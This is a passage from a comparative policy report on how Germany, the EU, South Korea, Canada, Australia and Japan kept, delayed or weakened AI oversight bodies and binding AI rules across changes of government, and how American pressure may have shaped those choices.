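Every member state had to name its enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany's economy and justice ministries under Scholz had chosen the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Scholz's government left office without passing their draft implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*.

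Merz gave the task to a new digital ministry and kept the same agency. The ministry's own draft law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, 2025), is dated 11 September 2025. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute on the digital society, welcomed the draft but pointed out that the deadline had already passed.

The cabinet approved the bill in February 2026, according to *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a statement by Bitkom, the German digital industry association. The Bundestag planned to pass it on 11 June, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The agency received its powers on 29 July 2026, almost a year late and two days after the AI Omnibus took effect.

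The change of government can explain only part of this delay. Merz had been chancellor for less than three months when the deadline passed, and his predecessor had left him a draft that had not become law. Merz's government then took more than a year to produce a law, and it kept the draft's choice of main authority.

The agency's planned staffing did fall, by about two thirds. The earlier draft estimated that the agency would need 99.7 full-time specialist posts by 2027, plus 29.3 for support. The bill that Merz sent to parliament, the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), estimated 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 for support.

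The two estimates differ in scope. The later bill also gives tasks and posts to other bodies, including 13 specialist posts at the federal cyber-security agency. The earlier draft left the needs of other bodies blank, so the totals cannot be compared. The bill also allows more than four times as much each year for running costs such as IT systems, and it provides for a review that could lead to more staff. Still, the planned staff at the main authority fell by two-thirds, leaving it with far fewer people of its own than the previous government thought necessary.

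Another provision of the bill restricts the agency's supervision of the federal government. If the agency suspects that a federal tax authority is using AI unlawfully, it can enforce the act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case, even though the tax authority is part of the ministry's own administration.

The emphasis on business also grew. The earlier draft would have created an "AI market surveillance act", and Merz's version added the promotion of innovation to the title. In a resolution passed with the law, the Bundestag praised the aim of a framework with little bureaucracy but also called for capable and uniform supervision across the country.

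Klaus Müller, a former Green politician who became the agency's president under Scholz, still leads it. In a statement on the day the law took effect, he called the agency an "enabler" for companies and promised that it would protect basic rights (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency will handle complaints, check compliance and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision.

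Germany therefore kept the authority, delayed its powers and planned a smaller staff for it. EU law helps to explain why Germany kept the authority, because it requires a German government to have one, though the government could choose a different agency. This protection does not extend to staffing, on which the two governments' plans differ most.

Germany's delay also affected EU policy. One of the official reasons for the AI Omnibus was that national authorities were not in place on time, and the governments responsible then voted in the Council on postponing the obligations. There is no evidence that Germany was slow on purpose. But even without a change of government, a member state that dislikes an EU rule can weaken the case for applying it on time by preparing for it slowly.

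### Eight months compared with one day

The Commission's proposal took 250 days to become law, while Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. During those months Parliament removed the Commission's control over the start date, kept the registration requirement for some systems and added a prohibition. Companies and campaigners could read each version and lobby against it, but nobody had a comparable chance to amend Trump's revocation.

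This was fast by European standards, however. The AI Act itself had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Lawmakers moved quickly because, without an agreement, the high-risk obligations would have started automatically on 2 August 2026. The automatic start protected the rules against deadlock and gave everyone who wanted a delay a reason to compromise.

A slow amendment procedure mainly protects a statute from one leader acting alone. It did not prevent the delay in the EU because most of the people whose consent was needed wanted more time. In March, 569 members of the European Parliament voted in favour, so the delay did not depend on a single party or on the nationalists' gains in the 2024 election.

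The new dates fall before the next European election, in 2029, so the current Parliament and Commission can postpone them again. That would take another proposal and another round of votes. The Commission can leave the AI Office short of staff or open few investigations without a proposal or a vote. Companies would notice long before a court or Parliament could establish that the office was failing to enforce the law.

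## South Korea: an AI law passed during an impeachment

In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed a general law on AI, twelve days after impeaching the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol. Only the European Union had passed such a law before. On 3 June 2025, Koreans elected Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party as president. Lee inherited a safety institute and a law that had not yet taken effect, and he kept both.

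### An institute older than its law

Yoon's government announced in May 2024, the month it hosted the Seoul summit, that it would create an AI safety institute. In October it said the institute would open the next month inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. No act mentioned the institute yet, so it began as an administrative decision, like its British counterpart. Early plans gave it at least 30 staff and 10 to 20 billion won a year, roughly $7 million to $14 million.

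The Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened on 27 November in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, with a remit that included the abuse of AI and loss of control over it (The Korea Times, 2024). According to its website (Korea AISI, *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*), its main job is to evaluate the risks of AI models and systems and find ways to reduce them, and it also has a commercial aim of helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad.

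The first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a computer scientist at Seoul Women's University who specialises in AI ethics. At the opening, he told reporters that the institute was not a regulator and that he hoped the Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. An Assembly committee had unanimously approved the bill the day before.

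### Martial law and a near-unanimous vote

Six days after the opening, Yoon declared martial law.

| Date | Politics | The AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law; the Assembly votes it down within hours | |
| 14 December | The Assembly impeaches Yoon, which suspends him from office | |
| 17 December | | A second committee approves the bill |
| 26 December | | The Assembly passes it |
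| 27 December | The Assembly impeaches the acting president, Han Duck-soo | |
| 21 January 2025 | | The government of the next acting president, Choi Sang-mok, promulgates the Act |
| 4 April | The Constitutional Court removes Yoon | |
| 3 June | Lee wins the presidential election | |
| 22 January 2026 | | The Act takes effect |

The bill merged 19 earlier ones and passed by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (The Asia Business Daily, *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*). Yoon's People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats, so at least 68 of its members must have voted in favour. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, calls this "overwhelming bipartisan support". It is more striking because a day later the two sides were fighting over the impeachment of a second head of state.

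IAPP explained that Choi, as acting president, had 15 days to sign or veto the bill. Han and Choi vetoed several other bills that the Democratic Party had pushed through that winter, but Choi's government let this one become law.

The Democratic Party already controlled the Assembly when the Act passed, so Lee inherited a law that his own party had helped to write, along with an institute that his opponents had founded. That made his position quite different from Trump's in January 2025.

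### What the Act requires

The Act applies to companies that develop AI or build products or services on it, including foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users. It doesn't cover people who merely use AI, or systems that serve only national defence or security. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* is an English translation of the Act.

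Companies must tell people in advance when a product relies on generative AI, and they must label its output. More duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, explain results as far as they technically can, keep records and have a person supervise the system. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea.

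The part of the law closest to the institute's work covers the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and be ready to respond to accidents. Biden's revoked order used the same threshold, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the technology news site ZDNet Korea (2026), the science ministry has said that reaching the threshold would take tens of thousands of advanced chips running for months, and that no Korean company qualifies. The safety duty therefore applies only to foreign developers at present, if it applies to anyone.

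The science minister can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $23,000 at the exchange rate of late 2026, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative or ignoring an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties can therefore be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the violation. The maximum is tiny compared with the EU's fines, which rise with a company's turnover, and a large company might worry more about the publicity.

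Article 12 lets the minister run an AI safety institute to analyse risks, develop evaluation methods, research standards and work with foreign counterparts. But it does not require the minister to have one, and it gives the institute no right to demand a model. The minister holds the power to investigate companies. The Act therefore gives the institute a legal purpose but much weaker protection against closure than one might expect from a statute.

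### What Lee's government did with them

The Act left many details to a presidential decree, which Lee's government wrote. The ministry presented the draft in late 2025 and promised minimal regulation and reliable support, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. The decree and the Act took effect together on 22 January 2026, the date the Assembly had set.

The government then suspended enforcement. For at least a year, the ministry will advise companies instead of investigating or punishing them, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea’s AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026), which drew on The Korea Herald. The obligations are in force, and the ministry did not ask the Assembly before suspending enforcement, whereas the EU had to amend its law to postpone obligations. This report therefore classifies South Korea as a case in which the new government, under Lee, kept the body and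 delayed the rules.

The Assembly passed a first amendment on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. It merged nine bills and, as MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reported, mainly gave a legal basis to initiatives announced since the Act's passage. One was a new name for the presidential committee on AI, now the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Lee thus changed the committee that coordinates policy, but the article on the institute stayed where it was in the amended text, as translated by KLRI (2026), South Korea's state institute for legislation research. Further changes took effect on 21 July 2026, including a duty on public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, according to the newspaper Edaily.

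A larger revision may follow. In March 2026 the ministry convened more than 40 experts from universities, industry and civil society. ZDNet Korea obtained the ministry's list of possible changes, which includes replacing the computing threshold with a test of actual risk, narrowing the definition of high-impact AI, and making public bodies publish assessments of how their AI systems affect people. The changes would loosen the law in some respects and tighten it in others. An unnamed industry source told ZDNet Korea that revising the Act after two months showed how unstable it was. The daily Kyunghyang Shinmun reported complaints that the Act was too vague for companies to apply and too weak on safety and human rights.

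The institute itself shows no visible damage. Kim still led it in November 2026, two years after his appointment, while the US centre went through two directors in one year. Lee raised the rank of its parent ministry by making the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, a deputy prime minister as well. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bae said the institute would lead the government's study of whether to join international projects on such models, according to ZDNet Korea. By October the institute was building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to the Electronic Times, another technology paper, which visited it.

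South Korea is weaker on access to models. Bae wrote that the government had checked the cyber abilities of recent models, as far as public availability allowed, and had found that plain prompts were enough to search for vulnerabilities and plan attacks. For Mythos, he relied on figures from the British institute. That institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Britain had no law on powerful models at the time, but its testers' long experience and close relationship with the developer did more to secure access than South Korea's law, which gives the Korean institute no right to it.

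The institute continues to speak in public. In March 2026 it published a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research by experts from many countries, and promised to translate the next edition. In a November interview with ZDNet Korea, Kim warned that the risks of AI were only beginning and that people who had never used it could become victims. The translation and interview are better evidence of the director's freedom to speak than of his institute's output, because neither is a test result on a named model.

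The institute's funding is the hardest measure to judge because the published breakdown of the science ministry's budget has no line for it. The ministry's 2027 budget rises by 24.8% to 29.7 trillion won, of which 9.4 trillion is for spreading AI through the economy, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). This increase makes cuts to a small unit less likely but doesn't rule them out.

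### South Korea beside the United States

South Korea and the United States both elect a president separately from the legislature, and the winner can replace ministers and issue decrees immediately. Lee had more formal power over AI policy than most new American presidents, because his party had a majority in a single-chamber parliament and could have repealed the Act. But he had little time to prepare, because the post was vacant and he took office the day after the election. An American president-elect has about eleven weeks to draft orders. The short transition might explain why Lee's first month was quiet, but not why the quiet lasted eighteen months.

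Political hostility was at least as intense in Seoul as in Washington. Yoon, the outgoing president, had sent soldiers into parliament, and his opponents accused him of insurrection. In autumn 2025, Lee's majority replaced the broadcasting regulator, which ended the term of a chair Yoon had appointed, and passed a law to abolish the prosecution service. Democrats had long regarded both bodies as political enemies. These cases show that Korean governments can dismantle public bodies after a change of party, but Lee's government left the AI institute alone.

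The hostility did not extend to AI. The news site iNews24 counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (An, 2026). A conservative member, Kim Sung-won, wanted the state to designate and control models that threaten national security. A Democrat, Kim Hyun, wanted companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Another Democrat proposed exempting simple photo editing from the labelling rules, and the conservative Ahn Cheol-soo proposed dividing the labelling duty between developers and service providers. Members of both parties asked for both stricter rules and adjustments that suit business. In the United States, by contrast, the Republicans had promised before the 2024 election to repeal Biden's order.

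The difference in legal basis between the institute and the US centre is smaller than it looks. The Act did not take effect until Lee had been president for more than seven months, and until then the institute rested on the same kind of administrative decision as the US centre. Even afterwards, Article 12 let his minister close it. The Act may still have helped by requiring officials to produce a decree and guidelines by January 2026, because the new government would have had to decide explicitly to abandon that work. But the agreement between the parties, shown by the 260 votes for the Act, probably mattered more than the legal protection in its text.

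The Korean institute kept its mandate and its director after a bitter change of party in a presidential system. This refutes the strong form of the alternation hypothesis, which holds that such a change is enough by itself to bring down a young AI body. Alternation may still raise the risk, but evidence from one country is not enough to tell.

It is also unclear which of South Korea's differences from the United States protected the institute, because agreement between the parties and a new statute came at the same time. The two handovers also went in opposite political directions. South Korea's next presidential election is due in 2030, and a conservative victory would test the institute again, though probably not severely if the conservative party still wants tighter control of dangerous models. The short time since the handover is now less of a limitation, because Lee has governed for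 about as long as Trump had when American officials stopped the centre's reports.

### Whether there was anything to reverse

A sceptic could say that Lee kept his predecessor's AI policy because he agreed with it. Both parties want South Korea to catch up with the United States and China, and the institute, which had no powers, did not hinder this.

Yang (2025), writing in the journal of a state research institute, describes the Act as a mix of Europe's emphasis on rights and America's promotion of industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. South Korea's AI budget for 2026 nearly tripled to 9.9 trillion won, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The presidential council's action plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. None of the plan's twelve strategic areas, which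 include computing infrastructure, talent and regulatory reform, has safety in its title. When American executives called for slower development in autumn 2026, the council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, rejected the idea for South Korea, although he also wanted faster progress on verifying and controlling AI, the Electronic Times reported.

The objection is right about Lee's motives but wrong to claim that he had nothing to reverse. The Act imposes duties on companies, and industry had complained about them. A president who cared only about growth could have asked his majority to pass a law postponing those duties, as the EU did, or removing them. Lee's ministers instead suspended only the penalties. In November 2026 the council went further in the Act's favour by deciding that ministries should normally amend it or other existing laws before proposing new AI laws, according to OhmyNews.

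The objection also lends some support to the American hypothesis. If the Korean institute survived because the parties agreed about AI, then disagreement over AI, rather than the handover itself, is what endangers oversight bodies. Biden's treatment of Trump's first AI orders in 2021 is consistent with this.

South Korea's rules fit the pressure hypothesis better than its institute does. A government committed to economic competition postponed penalties that were already small, and it didn't need to blame its predecessor to do so. The suspension will last until at least 22 January 2027. In March 2026, ministry official Choi Woo-seok argued that regulation is hard to undo and needs careful design, ZDNet Korea reported. His ministry will decide whether to extend the suspension, and it doesn't need a vote to do so.

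## Canada, Australia and Japan: institutes without a change of ruling party

None of Canada, Australia and Japan has changed ruling party since setting up its testing institute, although Canada has changed prime minister once and Japan twice. All three institutes are still open, and the governments of Canada and Japan have announced plans to enlarge theirs. But the Canadian and Australian governments abandoned the binding AI rules they had planned, and Japan passed an AI law with no penalties. A change of ruling party may therefore not be the main danger to AI oversight.

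### Canada's institute and the bill that died

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its budget of about US$7 million a year is somewhat less than the US centre receives. The Government of Canada's launch announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes a dedicated office in the industry department that oversees research done elsewhere. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds projects scientists propose. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects the government chooses, in fields such as cybersecurity.

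This arrangement let Canada start quickly, because it drew on researchers already working in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. It probably also left the institute less able to test a company's model at short notice than its British counterpart, which employs its own testers. The Logic reported that officials had not decided at the launch whether the institute would try to examine models before release.

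Ministers presented the institute as part of a plan that also included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Hemmadi, a reporter at The Logic, dates that proposal to June 2022. The act would have placed new requirements on companies that develop or deploy "high-impact" AI systems and let the minister appoint a commissioner to help enforce them. The government put it in Bill C-27 with a new privacy law and a privacy tribunal.

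Bill C-27 died less than two months after the institute opened. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued. This ended the session and killed every unfinished bill, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* reports that a committee was still going through Bill C-27 clause by clause. The prorogation had nothing to do with AI, so it is not evidence that the government had turned against regulation. The next prime minister's actions are better evidence of the government's position.

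Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025, won an election in April and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech as minister, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News. He would concentrate on privacy and data protection. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* contrasts him with Trudeau, who had emphasised guardrails and signed the first binding international treaty on AI before he left.

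Solomon first said that Bill C-27 was "not gone" and that the government would re-examine it. He later told BetaKit that the government would not revive the AI act, though it might reuse parts of it, and that Canada needed rules that were "light, tight, [and] right". A change of leader was enough to end the act, even though the Liberals, who had proposed it, stayed in power.

### What the Canadian institute gained under Carney

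The institute kept working through the change. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note for Solomon from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. CIFAR announced ten research grants in June 2025 and two larger projects that November, one on AI-generated material in the courts and the other on bias against dialects in AI models. In July 2025 the institute also signed a C$1 million agreement with its British counterpart to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

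The project on dialects concerns bias, which British ministers had told their own institute in February 2025 to stop focusing on. Canada's institute also funds work against misinformation, a subject the Trump administration wanted removed from American guidance on AI risks. By this measure, the Canadian mandate survived better than the British or American one, perhaps because scientists outside the government choose many of the topics.

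In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) says the money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models", but doesn't say how many years it will cover. If the government spends it over five years, the institute's annual budget will double.

Still, the sum is under 2% of the C$2.7 billion that the government initially attached to the strategy. Canada has also committed C$150 million to LawZero, a Montreal organisation founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to develop safe AI, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). That is three times what the institute got at its launch.

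The federal budget of November 2026 also highlighted an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, Canada's leading developer of large AI models. The institute has agreed to work with Cohere on safety research and testing. The government will own part of a company whose models its institute may test, and the institute belongs to the department responsible for industry. A critical report on Cohere could lower the value of the government's investment, though there is no evidence that this has influenced the institute's work.

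### What access to OpenAI meant

The institute's most public test so far came after a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. News then emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. In March the government said Solomon would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office.

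On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But less than three weeks later he said the institute was still working to obtain access, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The first statement may have been premature, or OpenAI may have agreed to share the material but not yet handed it over.

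Either way, a minister investigating a company's conduct after eight deaths had to wait for that company's cooperation. He also gave the wait as a reason for not regulating yet, saying the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". If a government won't legislate without information it has no legal right to, a company can delay regulation by being slow to provide it.

### Binding rules return for chatbots

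Solomon's June 2026 strategy did not include a general AI law. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) accepted the decision to give up an act like the EU's, because the model had not spread and Europe was struggling to implement it. But he objected that the government offered a voluntary certification scheme and a promise of further work instead of firm transparency requirements. He also argued that more money for the institute could not solve problems such as automated hiring decisions or police use of AI.

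On 10 June, however, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would impose safety duties on social media and AI chatbots, and a new Digital Safety Commission would enforce them (Government of Canada, 2026). In April, Solomon had not said directly whether the planned law would cover chatbots. The shooting and the public anger at OpenAI probably made it harder to leave chatbots out.

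McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* puts the penalties at up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and at up to C$20 million or 5% for offences. In September Solomon promised a regulator "with teeth" that could impose fines in the billions. BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* noted that the bill had not yet become law.

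In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the Government of Canada argues that voluntary action by digital services has not kept up with the harms. This differs sharply from Solomon's first speech, and it is a change of direction under the same prime minister and minister, who had promised less regulation a year earlier. But the bill's duties concern children, harmful content and transparency. It would not restore the planned rules for high-impact systems such as hiring software, or address whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

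Alarm about the most advanced models grew later in the year. In September Solomon said that safe AI would require "global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation", and that he was discussing a "technology stability board" with other G7 governments (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The board would evaluate models before release. By December it still did not exist, although Solomon called it urgent. Canada had meanwhile joined an international declaration on AI safety, which critics dismissed as toothless (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, 2026).

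### Australia drops its guardrails and opens an institute

Australia's Labor government did almost the opposite of Canada. It worked on rules first and created an institute as it abandoned them. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep records, let people intervene and show that they complied. The options he put to the public included a dedicated AI act.

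After Labor won re-election in May 2025, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replaced Husic with Tim Ayres, and the work on guardrails "evaporated", according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended a pause on mandatory guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps.

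The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. One week later it published a National AI Plan without the guardrails it had proposed in 2024. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* The plan kept "established laws" as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute concluded that the government had shelved the proposal in favour of existing law and voluntary guidance.

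Husic's departure as minister seems to have mattered a great deal. He had driven the proposal, and nobody with comparable influence defended it afterwards. But the guardrails also faced economic objections, as the Productivity Commission's advice shows, so another minister might have dropped them too. Australia reversed its policy after an election that kept the same party and prime minister in office.

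Australia's institute began slowly. The government had promised to launch it in early 2026 with A$29.9 million over four years, or about US$5 million a year, around half the US centre's regular appropriation. The institute was still recruiting on 6 March, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026), which described the government's safety plan as little more than "a single dot point".

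In May the Australian institute signed an agreement with its British counterpart to share research and information about what advanced models can do. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the two would look particularly at cyber-attacks and might exchange staff. Kate Conroy, the Australian institute's general manager, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. It is too early to judge whether the institute will last, and it has not yet worked under a different minister or prime minister.

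### Japan under three prime ministers

Fumio Kishida's government opened Japan's AI Safety Institute in February 2024. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and started with about 23 people. In its first year it published voluntary guides for companies on evaluating AI systems and testing them for weaknesses with simulated attacks.

In February 2024 a team from Kishida's Liberal Democratic Party also outlined a law that would have placed duties on developers of the most powerful models, with penalties for violations. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 under Shigeru Ishiba, was much milder. It created a national headquarters for AI policy, led by the prime minister, and required the government to write a basic plan. Officials can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and can advise the companies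 involved. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines.

Ishiba's coalition had lost its majority in the lower house in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes to pass the Act. The law therefore has broader support than an ordinary government bill, and a different coalition is less likely to repeal it, particularly as it costs companies almost nothing.

Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba in October 2025. The centrist Komeito left her party's coalition, and the right-leaning Japan Innovation Party agreed to support her. This is the closest any of the three countries has come to a change of ruling party. In December Takaichi said her government would soon double the institute's staff and aim for about 200 people, roughly the size of the British institute. A target is weaker evidence than completed recruitment, but a nationalist prime minister who strongly favours economic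 growth planned to enlarge an institute that a more moderate predecessor had created.

### Weaker rules, surviving institutes

| Country | Binding rules | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The AI and Data Act died in January 2025, and Carney did not revive it; a bill covering chatbots followed in June 2026 | Kept, with another C$50 million promised |
| Australia | The government proposed ten guardrails in 2024 and dropped them in 2025 | Created as the guardrails were abandoned |
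| Japan | Parliament passed a law without penalties in 2025 | Kept, with plans to double its staff |

Governments in all three countries dropped binding AI rules or kept them light, while keeping or creating a testing institute. Britain's record is similar, since its planned AI bill never appeared and its institute received more money. The EU fits the pattern less well because it only postponed its obligations for high-risk systems and left its rules for the largest models in force.

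These cases are not independent, because the governments attend the same summits, deal with the same companies and copy each other's institutions. Most of the retreats from regulation also came in 2025, when many leaders were worried about falling behind in AI. The pattern therefore supports the pressure hypothesis, but it does not show that governments will always prefer institutes to rules.

Cost is the simplest explanation for the difference. Canada's institute started with C$10 million a year and Australia's with about A$7.5 million, so closing either would save almost nothing. But low cost was not enough to protect another Australian body. ADM+S reports that the government spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening a group of AI experts to advise it, then abandoned the plan. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) adds that the 2024–25 budget had included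 a combined A$21.6 million for this body and the National AI Centre.

The burden on companies explains more. The AI and Data Act and the guardrails would have cost companies money and exposed them to penalties, so they had reason to oppose both. A testing institute that depends on voluntary cooperation gives them little to oppose. Cohere could benefit from its agreement with the Canadian institute, because customers may trust a model more if a public body has helped to test it. This explanation also fits Japan, where the government easily passed an AI law that imposed no penalties.

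Institutes are also useful to security agencies. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments will also explore joint evaluations. A country without a technical body would have less to offer in such exchanges.

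In December Solomon gave the Canadian institute another C$2 million for research on cyber defence. Days earlier the government had disclosed an apparent attack on its export-control system that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Security concerns therefore help explain the institute's growth in 2026, but they explain its survival in 2025 less well, when much of its research concerned misinformation, courts and language.

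Australia's record suggests that institutes may also survive because they can take the place of rules. A government that drops a promised law needs something to show that it still takes the danger seriously. The Australian government announced its institute a week before confirming that it had dropped the guardrails, and it gave the institute a role in its alternative plan to rely on existing laws. If this reading is right, the institute made it easier to give up the guardrails, so the survival of institutes is not simply good news for oversight. Canada's government, by contrast, created its institute to work alongside a binding law, and the institute outlived the law by accident.

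### Counterexamples

The Australian advisory group is the clearest exception among the bodies, since the same government planned it and ended it. It would have brought in people from civil society, industry and universities to give independent advice, which makes it more like the British AI Council, which Sunak's government closed, than a testing institute. No government in the international network is known to have closed its testing institute.

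Canada's Bill C-34, the main exception among binding rules, shows that a government can return to such rules without a change of ruling party when a specific harm angers the public. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images similarly followed a scandal. Both measures target harms that voters can easily picture, unlike the AI and Data Act, which covered a general category of "high-impact" systems.

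A stronger test would be a country where a party hostile to regulation takes over an institute from its founders. Chile came close to this in March 2026, when José Antonio Kast, a right-wing president who wants less regulation, succeeded the left-wing Gabriel Boric. Boric's government had proposed a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk, and the lower house passed it in October 2025. But the bill was still in the Senate when Kast took office, and Chile had no AI testing institute, so its handover can show what happens to planned rules but not whether a testing body survives.

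Australia may be a better test. Its next federal election is due by May 2028, before the institute's four years of funding run out. Canada must hold an election by October 2029, just before its institute's original five-year budget ends, so the winner will soon have to decide whether to renew the funding.

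## American pressure on other countries' oversight

Canada, Australia and Japan kept their ruling parties, but from January 2025 they had to deal with a new American administration that opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies. Britain, the EU and South Korea had to deal with it too. The change of government in Washington may therefore have weakened AI oversight in countries whose own governments stayed in office.

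### Why seven jurisdictions may not be seven cases

A comparison between countries treats each government's decision as separate evidence. But if several countries weaken their rules because one government changed course, their decisions may amount to little more than one. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s to a comparison of marriage customs across societies because some of them might have copied their customs from others.

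A formula from survey statistics shows how quickly such links reduce the evidence. If every pair of n cases has the same correlation ρ, their average is as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, an arbitrary figure chosen for illustration, seven jurisdictions are as informative as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent ones.

The AI institutes that have survived are not independent successes either, because several governments modelled theirs on Britain's, and membership of an international network gives each of them a reason to keep one. Countries without a change of government are also a less reliable comparison group, because the American handover of 2025 could have affected them too.

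Governments can also make similar policy changes without any pressure because they are reacting to the same event, such as the release of Anthropic's Mythos. Evidence of American influence therefore has to show what American officials demanded and that other governments changed course afterwards.

### The Paris summit

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their control of American technology companies.

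The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and so did Britain, as Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the EU. At most one of the six other jurisdictions therefore followed the American example. This is only a weak test of their independence, because the declaration imposed no obligations and signing it had few drawbacks for them.

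Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance's speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". His wording would have reassured Washington, because Vance accused European governments of suppressing free speech at the same conference that day.

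Later that month, press reports relying on unnamed Labour sources linked the delay of Labour's AI bill to a wish to align with the Trump administration. Ministers gave other reasons in public. If the sources were right, American influence deprived the British institute of the legal powers Labour had planned for it.

### Trade demands on digital rules

On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burdened American companies. Such threats can work. That June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. No similar case involving an AI rule is known.

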